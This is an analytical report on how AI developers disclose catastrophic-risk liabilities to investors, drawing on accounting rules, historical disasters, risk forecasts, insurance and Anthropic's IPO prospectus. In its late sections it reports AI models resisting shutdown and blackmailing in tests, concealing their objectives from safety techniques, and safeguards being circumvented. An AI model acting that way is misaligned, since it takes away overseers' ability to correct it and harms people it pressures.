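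OpenAI has to assess all these cases because they are existing situations, and its auditors apply the same standard even though it is private. The public mostly cannot see the results. Cape Fear Advisors notes that OpenAI's audited 2025 figures, which showed revenue of $13.07 billion, came out through the journalist Ed Zitron, not through a filing. A $100 million verdict in one death case would be less than 1 percent of that revenue, and OpenAI could reasonably call it immaterial. A state's case could cost much more, since penalties may multiply with the number of violations or users.

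The size of such verdicts depends partly on whether an AI system counts as a product or a service, which courts have not settled. Almazora reported that Anthropic told investors the answer could affect how much liability it bears. People injured by a defective product can often win without proving negligence, whereas people injured by a service usually have to prove it. Until courts decide, a developer has a defensible reason to tell investors that it cannot estimate its losses.

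### Promises to pay customers' losses

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. AI developers commonly promise to defend business customers, and pay the damages, if a copyright owner sues over a model's output. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses indemnities with no cap and that insurance did not cover all of the Bartz settlement. If 1,000 customers each lost a $10 million case that Anthropic had promised to cover, Anthropic would owe $10 billion.

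A separate US rule, ASC 460, governs guarantees and many indemnities. FASB wrote it in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden large obligations from investors. A company must record the fair value of most guarantees on the day it makes them. It must also disclose the most it could have to pay, or that the contract sets no limit, even if the chance of paying is remote.

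The guarantee rule is the closest US accounting comes to compulsory disclosure of tail risk. A company with a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying out on a $5 billion guarantee must disclose the $5 billion, but it may omit a $5 billion lawsuit that it has the same chance of losing. Advocates of an AI rule can cite this difference because it shows that FASB has been willing to make companies report remote losses when they could be large.

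The rule helps less with AI indemnities than it might. FASB decided in 2003 that a software company's promise to cover copyright and patent claims resembles a product warranty, so the company does not record a liability when it signs the contract. Many software companies say in their notes, in nearly the same words, that they cannot determine the most they might have to pay and have not paid much in the past. A copyright indemnity also would not cover a chemical attack or a pandemic.

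### A pandemic that has not happened

Suppose a developer's own tests find that its latest model could help an amateur build a dangerous pathogen, and its safeguards block most such requests but not all. Nobody has released a pathogen, so the developer has no victims to pay. The first question in KPMG's decision tree is whether it is reasonably possible that the company has incurred a liability at the reporting date. Here the answer is no, so the developer neither records nor describes the risk in its financial statements.

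FASB considered cases like this in 1975, using the example of a company that runs a fleet of vehicles without insurance. The company knows that its drivers will injure people, and it may be able to estimate the cost quite well, but it cannot accrue for accidents that have not happened yet. FASB reasoned that the losses belong to the year in which they occur. It also stopped insurers from setting aside reserves for future catastrophes, as some had done. Companies do not have to disclose that they are uninsured against a risk, although FASB wrote that it did not discourage such disclosure.

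The probability of a future disaster therefore does not affect the reported liability. A developer that privately expected a 50 percent chance of a pandemic next year would report zero, the same as one that saw no chance at all. This rule is sensible for accounts meant to measure what a company owes today. Before 1975, companies could build up vague reserves in good years and release them in bad ones to make profits look smooth, and allowing guesses about future disasters would make that possible again.

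The developer's position would change the day after a pathogen was released. Claims would be almost certain to follow, so the developer could not stay silent merely because nobody had sued. It would have to judge whether it might lose. Investigators might need months to trace the pathogen, and longer to establish whether the attacker had used this company's model or could have managed without it. The developer would most likely describe the event, state that it could not estimate the loss, and accrue nothing for a year or more.

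### PG&E before and after the fires

That guess about timing has a precedent. PG&E, the electricity and gas utility for much of northern and central California, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 after its equipment started several deadly wildfires.

PG&E knew about wildfire risk, since its lines started hundreds of fires a year, most of them small. In its annual report for 2016, it listed wildfires among its risks and recorded $750 million for the Butte Fire of 2015, which began when a tree touched one of its lines. It recorded nothing for future fires because the rule did not allow it.

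Fires that broke out across northern California on October 8, 2017 killed 44 people and destroyed about 8,900 buildings. Within a week PG&E told investors that it had about $800 million of liability insurance, but it recorded no loss because the state had not yet determined what caused the fires. The state's investigators published their first major findings in mid-2018 and blamed PG&E's equipment for many of the fires. The company then recorded a loss of $2.5 billion, which it described as the low end of its range of estimated losses.

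The Camp Fire began on November 8, 2018, three days after PG&E filed its latest quarterly report. It killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise.

| Date | What PG&E reported | Total recorded for the 2017 and 2018 fires |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Quarterly report describes the October fires | Nothing |
| February 2018 | Annual report describes possible liability | Nothing |
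| June 2018 | Charge for most of the 2017 fires, at the low end of the range | $2.5 billion |
| November 13, 2018 | Notice that Camp Fire liability could exceed its insurance, then about $1.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| January 14, 2019 | Plan to file for bankruptcy, with possible liability above $30 billion | $2.5 billion |
| January 29, 2019 | Bankruptcy filing | $2.5 billion |
| February 28, 2019 | Annual report adds $1 billion for 2017 and $10.5 billion for the Camp Fire | $14 billion |

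PG&E did not record a cost for the Camp Fire until a month after it filed for bankruptcy. The $10.5 billion it recorded was the low end of a range, and PG&E said it could not estimate the high end. In 2019 the company agreed to settlements worth $25.5 billion with local governments, insurers and victims, nearly twice the total it had recorded in February.

PG&E followed the rule on timing and described each fire within days. Investors reacted to that news without waiting for the accounts, and the shares lost more than half their value in about a week after the Camp Fire began. The descriptions gave investors a useful early warning that a huge bill was possible, but the liability reached the balance sheet months later and was much too low.

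An AI developer would probably take longer than PG&E did to estimate its losses. PG&E could count burnt houses and use insurers' claims data and the findings of a state agency that investigates the causes of fires. California law also makes utilities pay for property that their equipment damages, even if they were not negligent. A developer facing claims over a pandemic would have no comparable agency and no settled rule of liability.

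### Lost lawsuits and a failed reform

To check whether companies warn investors about ordinary lawsuits, Fesler and Hagler (1989) and Desir, Fanning and Pfeiffer (2010) read the earlier filings of companies that had lost cases. Both studies found that some companies had not mentioned the case before losing it, and that few had estimated the loss in advance. Deloitte reports that SEC staff have often challenged companies that recorded a material liability without having disclosed it as a possibility in earlier filings. A larger body of research on environmental liabilities raises similar doubts about whether companies warn investors in advance.

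A weakness of these studies is that they start from suits that companies lost. A company may have had good reason to judge a loss remote and then lost anyway, and the studies leave out the suits that companies rightly ignored. Still, the gap appears in ordinary litigation, where companies have lawyers, precedents and a named opponent, so it is hard to expect much from the notes when a claim is unprecedented.

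In June 2008, FASB proposed a stronger rule after investors complained that they learned of large losses too late. A company would have had to report the amount a plaintiff claimed, or its own estimate of the most it could lose if the plaintiff named none, along with its view of the likely outcome. It would also have had to report some cases in which the chance of loss was remote, if they might end within a year and the loss could be severe. Companies could have reported cases together, or in rare instances withheld information, to avoid damaging their defence.

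Companies and their lawyers objected strongly, arguing that publishing a view of the likely outcome would give the plaintiff a starting price for a settlement. The company could also lose its legal privilege, which keeps lawyers' advice confidential, because auditors would need to see the advice behind the estimate. Many also pointed out that plaintiffs often claim far more than they could win, so the amounts would mislead investors. The Bartz case supports both sides. Disclosing the $1 trillion figure in 2025 would have warned investors that the suit could destroy Anthropic, but the company settled for 0.15 percent of that amount.

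FASB published a softer draft in July 2010. It no longer required companies to predict a case's outcome and relied more on public facts, such as the sum a plaintiff claimed or the damages an expert witness had put forward in court. It still required companies to disclose cases with only a remote chance of loss if the impact could be severe, and it required public companies to publish a table showing how their accruals had changed. Objections continued, in part because the table could reveal how much a company had set aside for one large case. Opponents also argued that the SEC could get better disclosure by enforcing the existing rule, and SEC staff were by then pressing companies harder for estimates. FASB dropped the project in July 2012.

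If FASB revived either draft, investors in AI companies would learn more about lawsuits such as the music publishers' claim, including large ones the company expected to win. But neither draft changed the definition of a loss contingency, so a developer could still leave out the pandemic until somebody released the pathogen.

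## Estimating a loss that has never happened

If a new rule required a developer to report its exposure to a pandemic before anyone released the pathogen, the company would have to estimate the chance of the disaster and its share of the cost with no past case to go on. Today's accounting rule lets a company say it cannot estimate a loss. Other industries have had to produce estimates anyway, for asbestos, hurricanes, reactors and oil wells.

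### What a clean record proves

If the chance of a catastrophe is p every year, the chance of five years without one is (1 − p)⁵. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would make the observed record less than 5 percent likely. Solving (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05 shows that five catastrophe-free years rule out only yearly chances above about 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With a one-in-three chance every year, five years would still pass without a catastrophe 13 percent of the time. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 in 100 would take about 300 catastrophe-free years, and ruling out 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000.

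If a company could lose $200 billion, a yearly chance of 1 in 100 means an expected loss of $2 billion a year, while a chance of 1 in 10,000 means $20 million. The company has a 95 percent chance of going five years without the loss in the first case and a 99.95 percent chance in the second, so five years without one provides almost no evidence about which estimate is right.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year, but AI changes too fast for that. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. The absence of a catastrophe in 2022 is therefore evidence about much weaker systems. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". For human extinction, the record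 is even less useful, because nobody could look back on a year in which it happened.

### Asbestos claims

Actuaries forecast the cost of future claims by multiplying the number of people exposed, the rate at which they fall ill, the share who sue and the average payment. Johns-Manville, the largest US asbestos maker, commissioned such a forecast before it filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. The forecast projected roughly 50,000 lawsuits costing about $2 billion. By the early 2000s the trust that took over Manville's liabilities had received more than half a million claims and was paying 5 percent of what it judged each one to be worth.

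Forecasts of asbestos disease were good, but forecasts of the lawsuits failed. William Nicholson and colleagues projected in 1982 that mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, would kill close to 3,000 Americans a year around 2000, and the actual number was about 2,500. In the litigation, law firms used mass X-ray screening to find many claimants who had scarred lungs but no disability. Once the main manufacturers were bankrupt, plaintiffs sued companies that had only used or sold asbestos products. The research institute RAND counted about 730,000 claimants, 8,400 defendants and $70 billion in spending through 2002.

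An AI developer could use the same method for harms that recur, such as bad advice or faulty code. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) multiplies the number of customers by the expected yearly claim from each. If a million customers each had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $50,000 loss, and their losses were independent, the developer would owe about $50 million a year, and the total would rarely differ from that by more than $3 million. If instead a single flaw had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of hitting all of them at once, the expected cost would still be $50 million a year, but the developer would owe $50 billion in the year it happened.

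A developer estimating its liability for a pandemic has no exposed population to count, no rate of illness and no record of who sues. Experience with asbestos suggests that who sues would be the hardest to predict, even if scientists could supply the other two.

### Hurricane models

Until the early 1990s, most insurers based hurricane premiums on their own past losses. Karen Clark, who founded the modelling firm AIR in 1987, instead simulated thousands of possible hurricane seasons, estimated the damage to insured buildings in each, and calculated what the insurers would owe. When Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in August 1992, AIR told its clients within hours that losses could exceed $13 billion. Losses eventually totalled about $15.5 billion, and eleven insurers failed.

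The models did worse in 2005, when the first estimates of insured losses from Hurricane Katrina mostly ran from $10 billion to $25 billion and private insurers ended up paying about $40 billion. The modellers had concentrated on wind, but much of the damage came from flooding after New Orleans' levees broke.

These models rely on a century of storm records and a good understanding of wind, and AI has no equivalent. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) concludes that an AI catastrophe model can only be calibrated by analogy with events such as cloud outages and software supply chain failures. One candidate is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and, by one estimate, cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion. Three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues,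 so the CrowdStrike failure is a useful guide to what happens if a widely used AI model fails everywhere on the same day, but it doesn't help estimate the losses from a pandemic.

Carpenter and colleagues reproduce a 2024 request in which the US government required terrorism insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb spreading 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium in central Atlanta. The request specified the street corner, the wind direction and the distance the material would travel, so insurers could estimate their losses without saying how likely the attack was. An AI developer could answer the same kind of question about a pathogen, although it would have to guess how courts would divide the blame.

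### Reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of a disaster before one had occurred. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale attempt to do this by breaking a catastrophe into smaller failures. Engineers can use experience with pipes and pumps to estimate the chance that a pipe breaks, that the pumps then fail to start, and that the backup fails too. They combine these estimates to get the chance of a meltdown, a method called probabilistic risk assessment.

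The 1975 Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had five severe meltdowns, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. That is about one in 2,900, or about seven times the estimate, although the Soviet and Japanese designs differed from the American ones in the study. At Fukushima, a single tsunami knocked out the backups to the main power supply together. Multiplying small probabilities is only reliable when the failures are independent or the engineers have allowed for the connection between them.

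The study got the mechanism partly right. It identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major sources of risk, and both were central to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A review panel had already found in 1978 that the study greatly understated its own uncertainty. The US regulator later began to study minor incidents at reactors and estimate how close each had come to a meltdown, which gives it evidence between disasters.

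AI developers also have incidents, including the test escapes that Anthropic disclosed, but there is no agreed account of the steps that lead from an incident to a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, and that this assumption suits general-purpose models poorly because their workings are opaque and users keep finding new uses for them.

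### Banks' trading losses

Since 1997 the SEC has required larger companies to publish figures on their exposure to market prices, and value at risk is one of the three formats it allows. A bank that reports a one-day value at risk of $50 million at 99 percent confidence expects to lose more than $50 million on one trading day in 100.

Jorion (2002) found that the value-at-risk figures eight US banks published in the late 1990s predicted how much their trading revenue would vary, so investors could use them to compare the banks' risks. Pérignon and Smith (2010) studied a larger group of US and international banks from 1996 to 2005. The banks disclosed more over time, but their figures did not become more accurate. Estimates from the most popular method, which replays past price changes on a bank's current holdings, contained very little information about future swings. In 2007 the Swiss bank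 UBS lost more than its value at risk on 29 days, when it should have expected two or three.

Value at risk would be useless for AI catastrophe even if a company calculated it perfectly. A company with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $200 billion, and no chance of any other loss, would have a yearly value at risk of zero at 99 percent confidence, because it would lose nothing in 999 years out of 1,000. Banking regulators have moved to expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. In this example, the average loss in the worst 1 percent of years is $20 billion. That is a much better warning, but it is proportional to the probability of the catastrophe, which nobody knows. Banks can check their models against about 250 trading days a year, whereas an AI developer has no losses of this kind to check against.

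### BP's oil well

BP published its annual report for 2009 a few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010. In the report, BP warned investors about accidents and equipment failures in drilling and leaks of oil and other hazardous material from its sites, but gave no probability or cost for a blowout. The explosion killed 11 people, and the well leaked for 87 days. BP recorded a charge of $32 billion that July, and by early 2018 its total cost had reached about $65 billion, about a third of what the company had been worth before the accident.

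BP had a worst-case estimate, but it was in a document for the offshore drilling regulator. Its 2009 exploration plan put the largest possible blowout at 162,000 barrels a day, and the actual flow started at about 62,000. However, the plan wrongly claimed that BP could respond to a blowout of the size it had estimated.

An investor with the plan could have worked out a rough cost. A leak of 162,000 barrels a day for 30 days, at the maximum federal fine of $4,300 a barrel for gross negligence, comes to about $21 billion before any compensation or cleanup. Thirty days was a plausible length, since a Mexican well in the same gulf had leaked for more than nine months in 1979 and 1980. The estimate leaves out the chance of a blowout, but investors would have learned much more from it than from the annual report.

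Nobody has set a price per infection for AI developers, the way Congress set a price per barrel spilled for oil companies. A developer could still estimate how many people a given pathogen might kill, and publish its assumptions about the rest of its loss estimate.

### Models of AI losses

The most detailed attempt so far to put AI risk in dollars concerns crime, which has a long record. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They first estimated these figures without AI, then estimated how each would change if attackers had a model that could pass certain hacking tests.

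As an invented example, if 100 groups each made 10 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeeded, and each success caused $2 million of damage, annual losses would be $100 million. If AI doubled all four factors, losses would rise sixteenfold to $1.6 billion. Errors multiply in the same way, so an analyst who guessed every factor at half its true value would underestimate the losses by a factor of 16.

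Nine security experts estimated the factors for one ransomware scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, play five different experts. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance that each step of an attack would succeed were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower, and the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated ones. One human expert apparently ignored the starting value without AI and gave a figure that was a third of it.

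Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with late-2025 AI, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which explains the approach, describes the field as still in its infancy.

Estimating losses from catastrophes takes a further step, because analysts must first identify the possible disasters. Carpenter and colleagues write losses over time as a sum, X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t), where N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t and each Z is the cost of one. To estimate these losses, they propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters assign each a probability and a cost, with the exercise repeated regularly. This would reduce the number of disasters nobody has imagined, but the underwriters' probabilities would still be opinions.

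Governments have started asking for estimates anyway. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "state of the art" risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues note, does not define the term. After a workshop with 22 experts, they reported no consensus on what the state of the art is.

### What forecasters expect

Without data, the usual substitute is to ask people for estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The survey asked for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. If the risk were constant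 from year to year, those answers would correspond to yearly chances of about 3.9, 4.8 and 1.7 percent, respectively.

The threshold is a poor measure of what a company itself would lose, so these figures don't settle the matter, high as they look. Fifty deaths at $10 million each come to $500 million, which Anthropic could pay easily, while the other way to meet the threshold is a loss of $100 billion. The forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, where an operator or a criminal might be blamed and the developer might pay little.

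The institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. In September 2026 it asked four leading AI models a similar question and reported the results in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Who forecast, in median terms | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, assuming slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
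| Experts, assuming rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The AI models forecast a 0.01 percent chance of such a catastrophe within the next 12 months. If it would wipe out a company worth $1.75 trillion, the expected loss over the coming year is $175 million. On the same day, the same models also forecast a 6 percent chance by 2050, which averages about 0.25 percent a year, or an expected annual loss of $4.4 billion. A company could report the smaller figure by disclosing only its exposure for the year ahead.

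Surveys with vaguer questions give larger numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The question had no end date, so nobody can turn the answers into a yearly rate. The organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked their self-selected audience an adapted version of the question, and the median answer was about 50 percent.

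Forecasters' track records do not show whose estimates of AI risk to believe. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent, about eight times higher. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored the participants on 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and domain experts had done equally well overall.

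Experts have also been poor at predicting AI itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave an even chance of this by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Forecasters who expect AI to advance too slowly will probably underestimate its risks, since the experts in the table gave a fivefold higher chance of catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress. Faster progress might also bring better defences sooner, so it is unclear how much to adjust their estimates.

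### Insurance as an outside estimate

An insurer has its own money at stake, so its price is a more impartial estimate of the risk than the company's own. If a policy that pays $100 million costs $3 million a year, the insurer probably thinks the annual chance of a full payout is below 3 percent, because the premium must also cover its expenses and profit.

Much of the insurance market is now trying to avoid covering AI. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, wrote an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI, intended for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it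 had no plans to use the exclusions yet. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) found that the trend continued in July.

Most policies, however, still don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues call this silent cover, because the insurer may owe money for AI losses without having charged for them. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this could lead to disputed claims. A few insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London back a policy for losses when AI tools underperform.

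These policies mostly protect businesses that use AI, so an exclusion in an accountant's policy shows little about the risk of a developer's collapse. Developers' own cover is small compared with their possible losses. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources disputed that figure as too high. Even $300 million is only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Anthropic has warned that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

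Insurers may have set no price because they cannot tell how large a loss could be, rather than because they think catastrophe is likely. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they withdrew terrorism cover because they had mispriced the risk and could not tell how large the next loss might be. The withdrawal grounded aircraft and halted construction projects whose lenders required cover, until the government agreed to share future losses. No attack on that scale has hit the United States since.

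For decades, no private insurer has put a price on the largest losses from a nuclear accident. According to Trout and colleagues, US insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs any losses beyond that.

Developers may also have little reason to buy more insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether they would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm they cause. Bankruptcy already caps shareholders' losses, so paying to insure against claims beyond the company's assets would mainly benefit victims.

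When insurers won't quote a price for a risk, even though they could profit from selling the cover, it suggests they don't trust anyone's estimate enough to risk money on it. That is some evidence against a company that claims to know the chance is negligible. Catastrophe bonds could in principle produce a price, because their investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens and demand interest to match. Trout and colleagues doubt that this would work soon, since investors know far less than the developers and somebody would still have to assess the risk first. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so the report's forecast that businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 deserves some caution.

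### Is a bad number worse than none?

Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the percentages AI researchers quote for human extinction sound scientific but have no data behind them. The objection is stronger for a company filing, where readers would trust a guess more because it appeared near audited figures. Banks and nuclear engineers both published precise estimates that proved too low, and a developer choosing its own assumptions would have an obvious motive to underestimate its risk. An investor reassured by a false 1 in 10,000 could be worse off than one who knew that nobody had a good estimate.

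The main reply is that investors already make some allowance for disaster, even if it is zero, when they buy shares at a given price. A published estimate gives them a figure to dispute. Murray and colleagues hope that specific figures will let experts find exactly where they disagree. For example, reviewers could show that the Reactor Safety Study's error margins were too narrow because the study had published them, along with the chain of failures behind each result.

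The size of a loss that has never happened is easier to estimate than its probability. BP's worst-case estimate of the flow rate was within a factor of three of the actual rate, and insurers can estimate what a radioactive bomb in Atlanta would cost them. Probability estimates for AI catastrophe differ by far more than a factor of three, so an expected cost calculated from them would be just as unreliable. A developer could avoid this problem by publishing the estimated loss under a stated scenario, along with its assumptions about deaths, liability and insurance, and giving any probability separately as a range.

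*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes five levels of analysis, from a single worst case to a family of curves that give the probability of each degree of harm and the analyst's confidence in that estimate. A developer could do the first level now. The fifth would require knowledge that nobody has, so any curves a company published today would mostly reflect its own opinions.

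Ranges also have a weakness, because a company can make one so wide that it is never wrong. "Between $20 million and $2 billion a year" is an honest range for a $200 billion loss, but it gives an investor little to act on. It would be more useful if the company published it every year using the same method. Investors could learn which of Jorion's banks were taking more risk even though the banks' figures were imperfect. Similarly, if a developer's range rose tenfold after it tested a new model, investors would learn something important even if both ranges were wrong.

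## Risk factors: what AI companies already tell investors

No rule yet requires AI developers to publish a range or a scenario for their worst losses, so investors have to rely mostly on the risk factors. Anthropic's risk factors section is unusually long and grim, which makes it a good test of how much investors can learn from words alone.

### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, or 28 percent. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, which would take most people nearly five hours to read. Meta's risk section had 15,600 words when it went public in 2012. SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Ortutay. Length alone proves little, though, because companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, according to Jay Ritter, who studies stock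 market listings at the University of Florida (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

Anthropic kept revising the document. In September, TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) reported that Reuters had seen an earlier draft with about 80 pages on risk. The passages that journalists quoted come from the October 26 version. Anthropic filed the third amendment, *S-1/A-3*, on November 17, two days before trading began.

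In its most widely reported sentence, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build or run it without proper safeguards. It added that the danger would be greatest if the systems were misused, weaponised or replicated, or if they could act with a high degree of autonomy.

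The company was more specific about misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing something other than what its developers intended. ABC News reported that the company wrote that an AI system could take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention" because of misalignment, a badly specified objective or behaviour aimed at preserving itself. According to Mills, Anthropic told investors that AI models, including its own, have already behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down.

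Anthropic also warned that it could lose track of what happens inside its own business. It said its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes the company as saying that misaligned behaviour in this work could introduce weaknesses into its systems or into the training of future models. Anthropic added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Mills notes that the company also admitted the models may work too fast for human reviewers to keep up.

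This warning affects all the others because Item 303 requires executives to report the trends and uncertainties they know about. If Anthropic understands its own models less well each year, it will have less to report, even if the danger is growing.

Anthropic listed malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure as misuse risks, and said that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. It described its safeguards as "incomplete" and said that they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It had already announced in September that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, as Ortutay reported.

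Anthropic also told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Sellers reports that the company also disclosed the rising cost of its directors' and officers' insurance, which covers executives when investors or regulators sue them.

The company also acknowledged a conflict between safety and sales, telling prospective shareholders, as few companies do, that commercial success could make its product more dangerous. It said its success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

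Anthropic presented each of these dangers as a threat to its reputation, business or finances, because Item 105 requires companies to disclose risks to the investment. Investors can therefore learn from the section how an AI disaster might start, but very little about who else it would hurt or how badly.

### What it left out

Anthropic's prospectus probably does not give a probability of catastrophe, a range of possible losses or a worked-out scenario. The journalists who went through it reported none of these, and neither did Mowshowitz, who read it much more closely. Any of the three would have been headline news.

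As the previous section's examples show, a company might leave out a probability because nobody has a good way to estimate it. Other figures require no forecast. Anthropic knows the exact limits of its insurance policies, how often its safeguards fail in testing, how many incidents its staff have logged and roughly what share of its safety research its models now do.

Anthropic has published figures of this kind elsewhere. In a 2025 test, its Claude Opus 4 model read fictional emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84 percent of the runs. Anthropic had designed the artificial scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure does not estimate the chance of blackmail in ordinary use. But a table of such results for each new model would let investors see whether the problem was getting better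 or worse, which a statement that models have behaved this way does not show.

### What Anthropic's people say in public

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, first gave his estimate in a 2023 podcast interview, putting the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25 percent. Nolan describes this as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's wording is broader than extinction and includes deliberate misuse. He gave no end date, so nobody can turn the range into a yearly risk.

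In September 2026, seven weeks before the prospectus came out, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research and is the researcher whose odds Semafor reported, replied publicly that Coxon was right. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade at more than 10 percent. He also acknowledged that Anthropic still has no plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

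Hubinger's 10 percent estimate works out at about 1 percent a year if "within the decade" means the next ten years, or about 2.4 percent a year if it means by the end of 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly, and that question asked only about the death of a tenth of humanity. Hubinger's estimate is far outside the usual range of expert opinion, at least if it means by the end of 2030.

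Hubinger also said that the risk from current models is low, citing the company's own risk report, and that he was worried about future systems that can improve themselves. These remarks, which many headlines left out, make his statement easier to reconcile with a prospectus that treats today's products as fairly ordinary. But people who buy shares are mostly paying for future profits, which Anthropic expects to earn with future models.

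The prospectus describes ways things could go wrong, some events that have already happened and a gap in the insurance. The public statements by Amodei and Hubinger show how seriously people at the top of the company take the danger. Their probability estimates are of little use for choosing between shares, for the reasons given in the section on materiality. They are more useful for predicting how Anthropic will behave, since an executive who believes in a one-in-four chance of catastrophe may well give up revenue to reduce it.

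Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. On November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Investors who took Amodei's odds seriously would have been less surprised than those who relied on the prospectus.

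### Unusually candid, or softer than the company's beliefs?

Mills called the prospectus "an unusually candid warning", and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) called its disclosures unusually exhaustive. The admissions that hurt the company are the best evidence for this view. A business customer could reasonably hesitate to buy from a supplier whose models conceal their objectives, and a plaintiff could quote the line about incomplete safeguards in court. Anthropic could have written a much blander section and still met the usual standard for technology companies.

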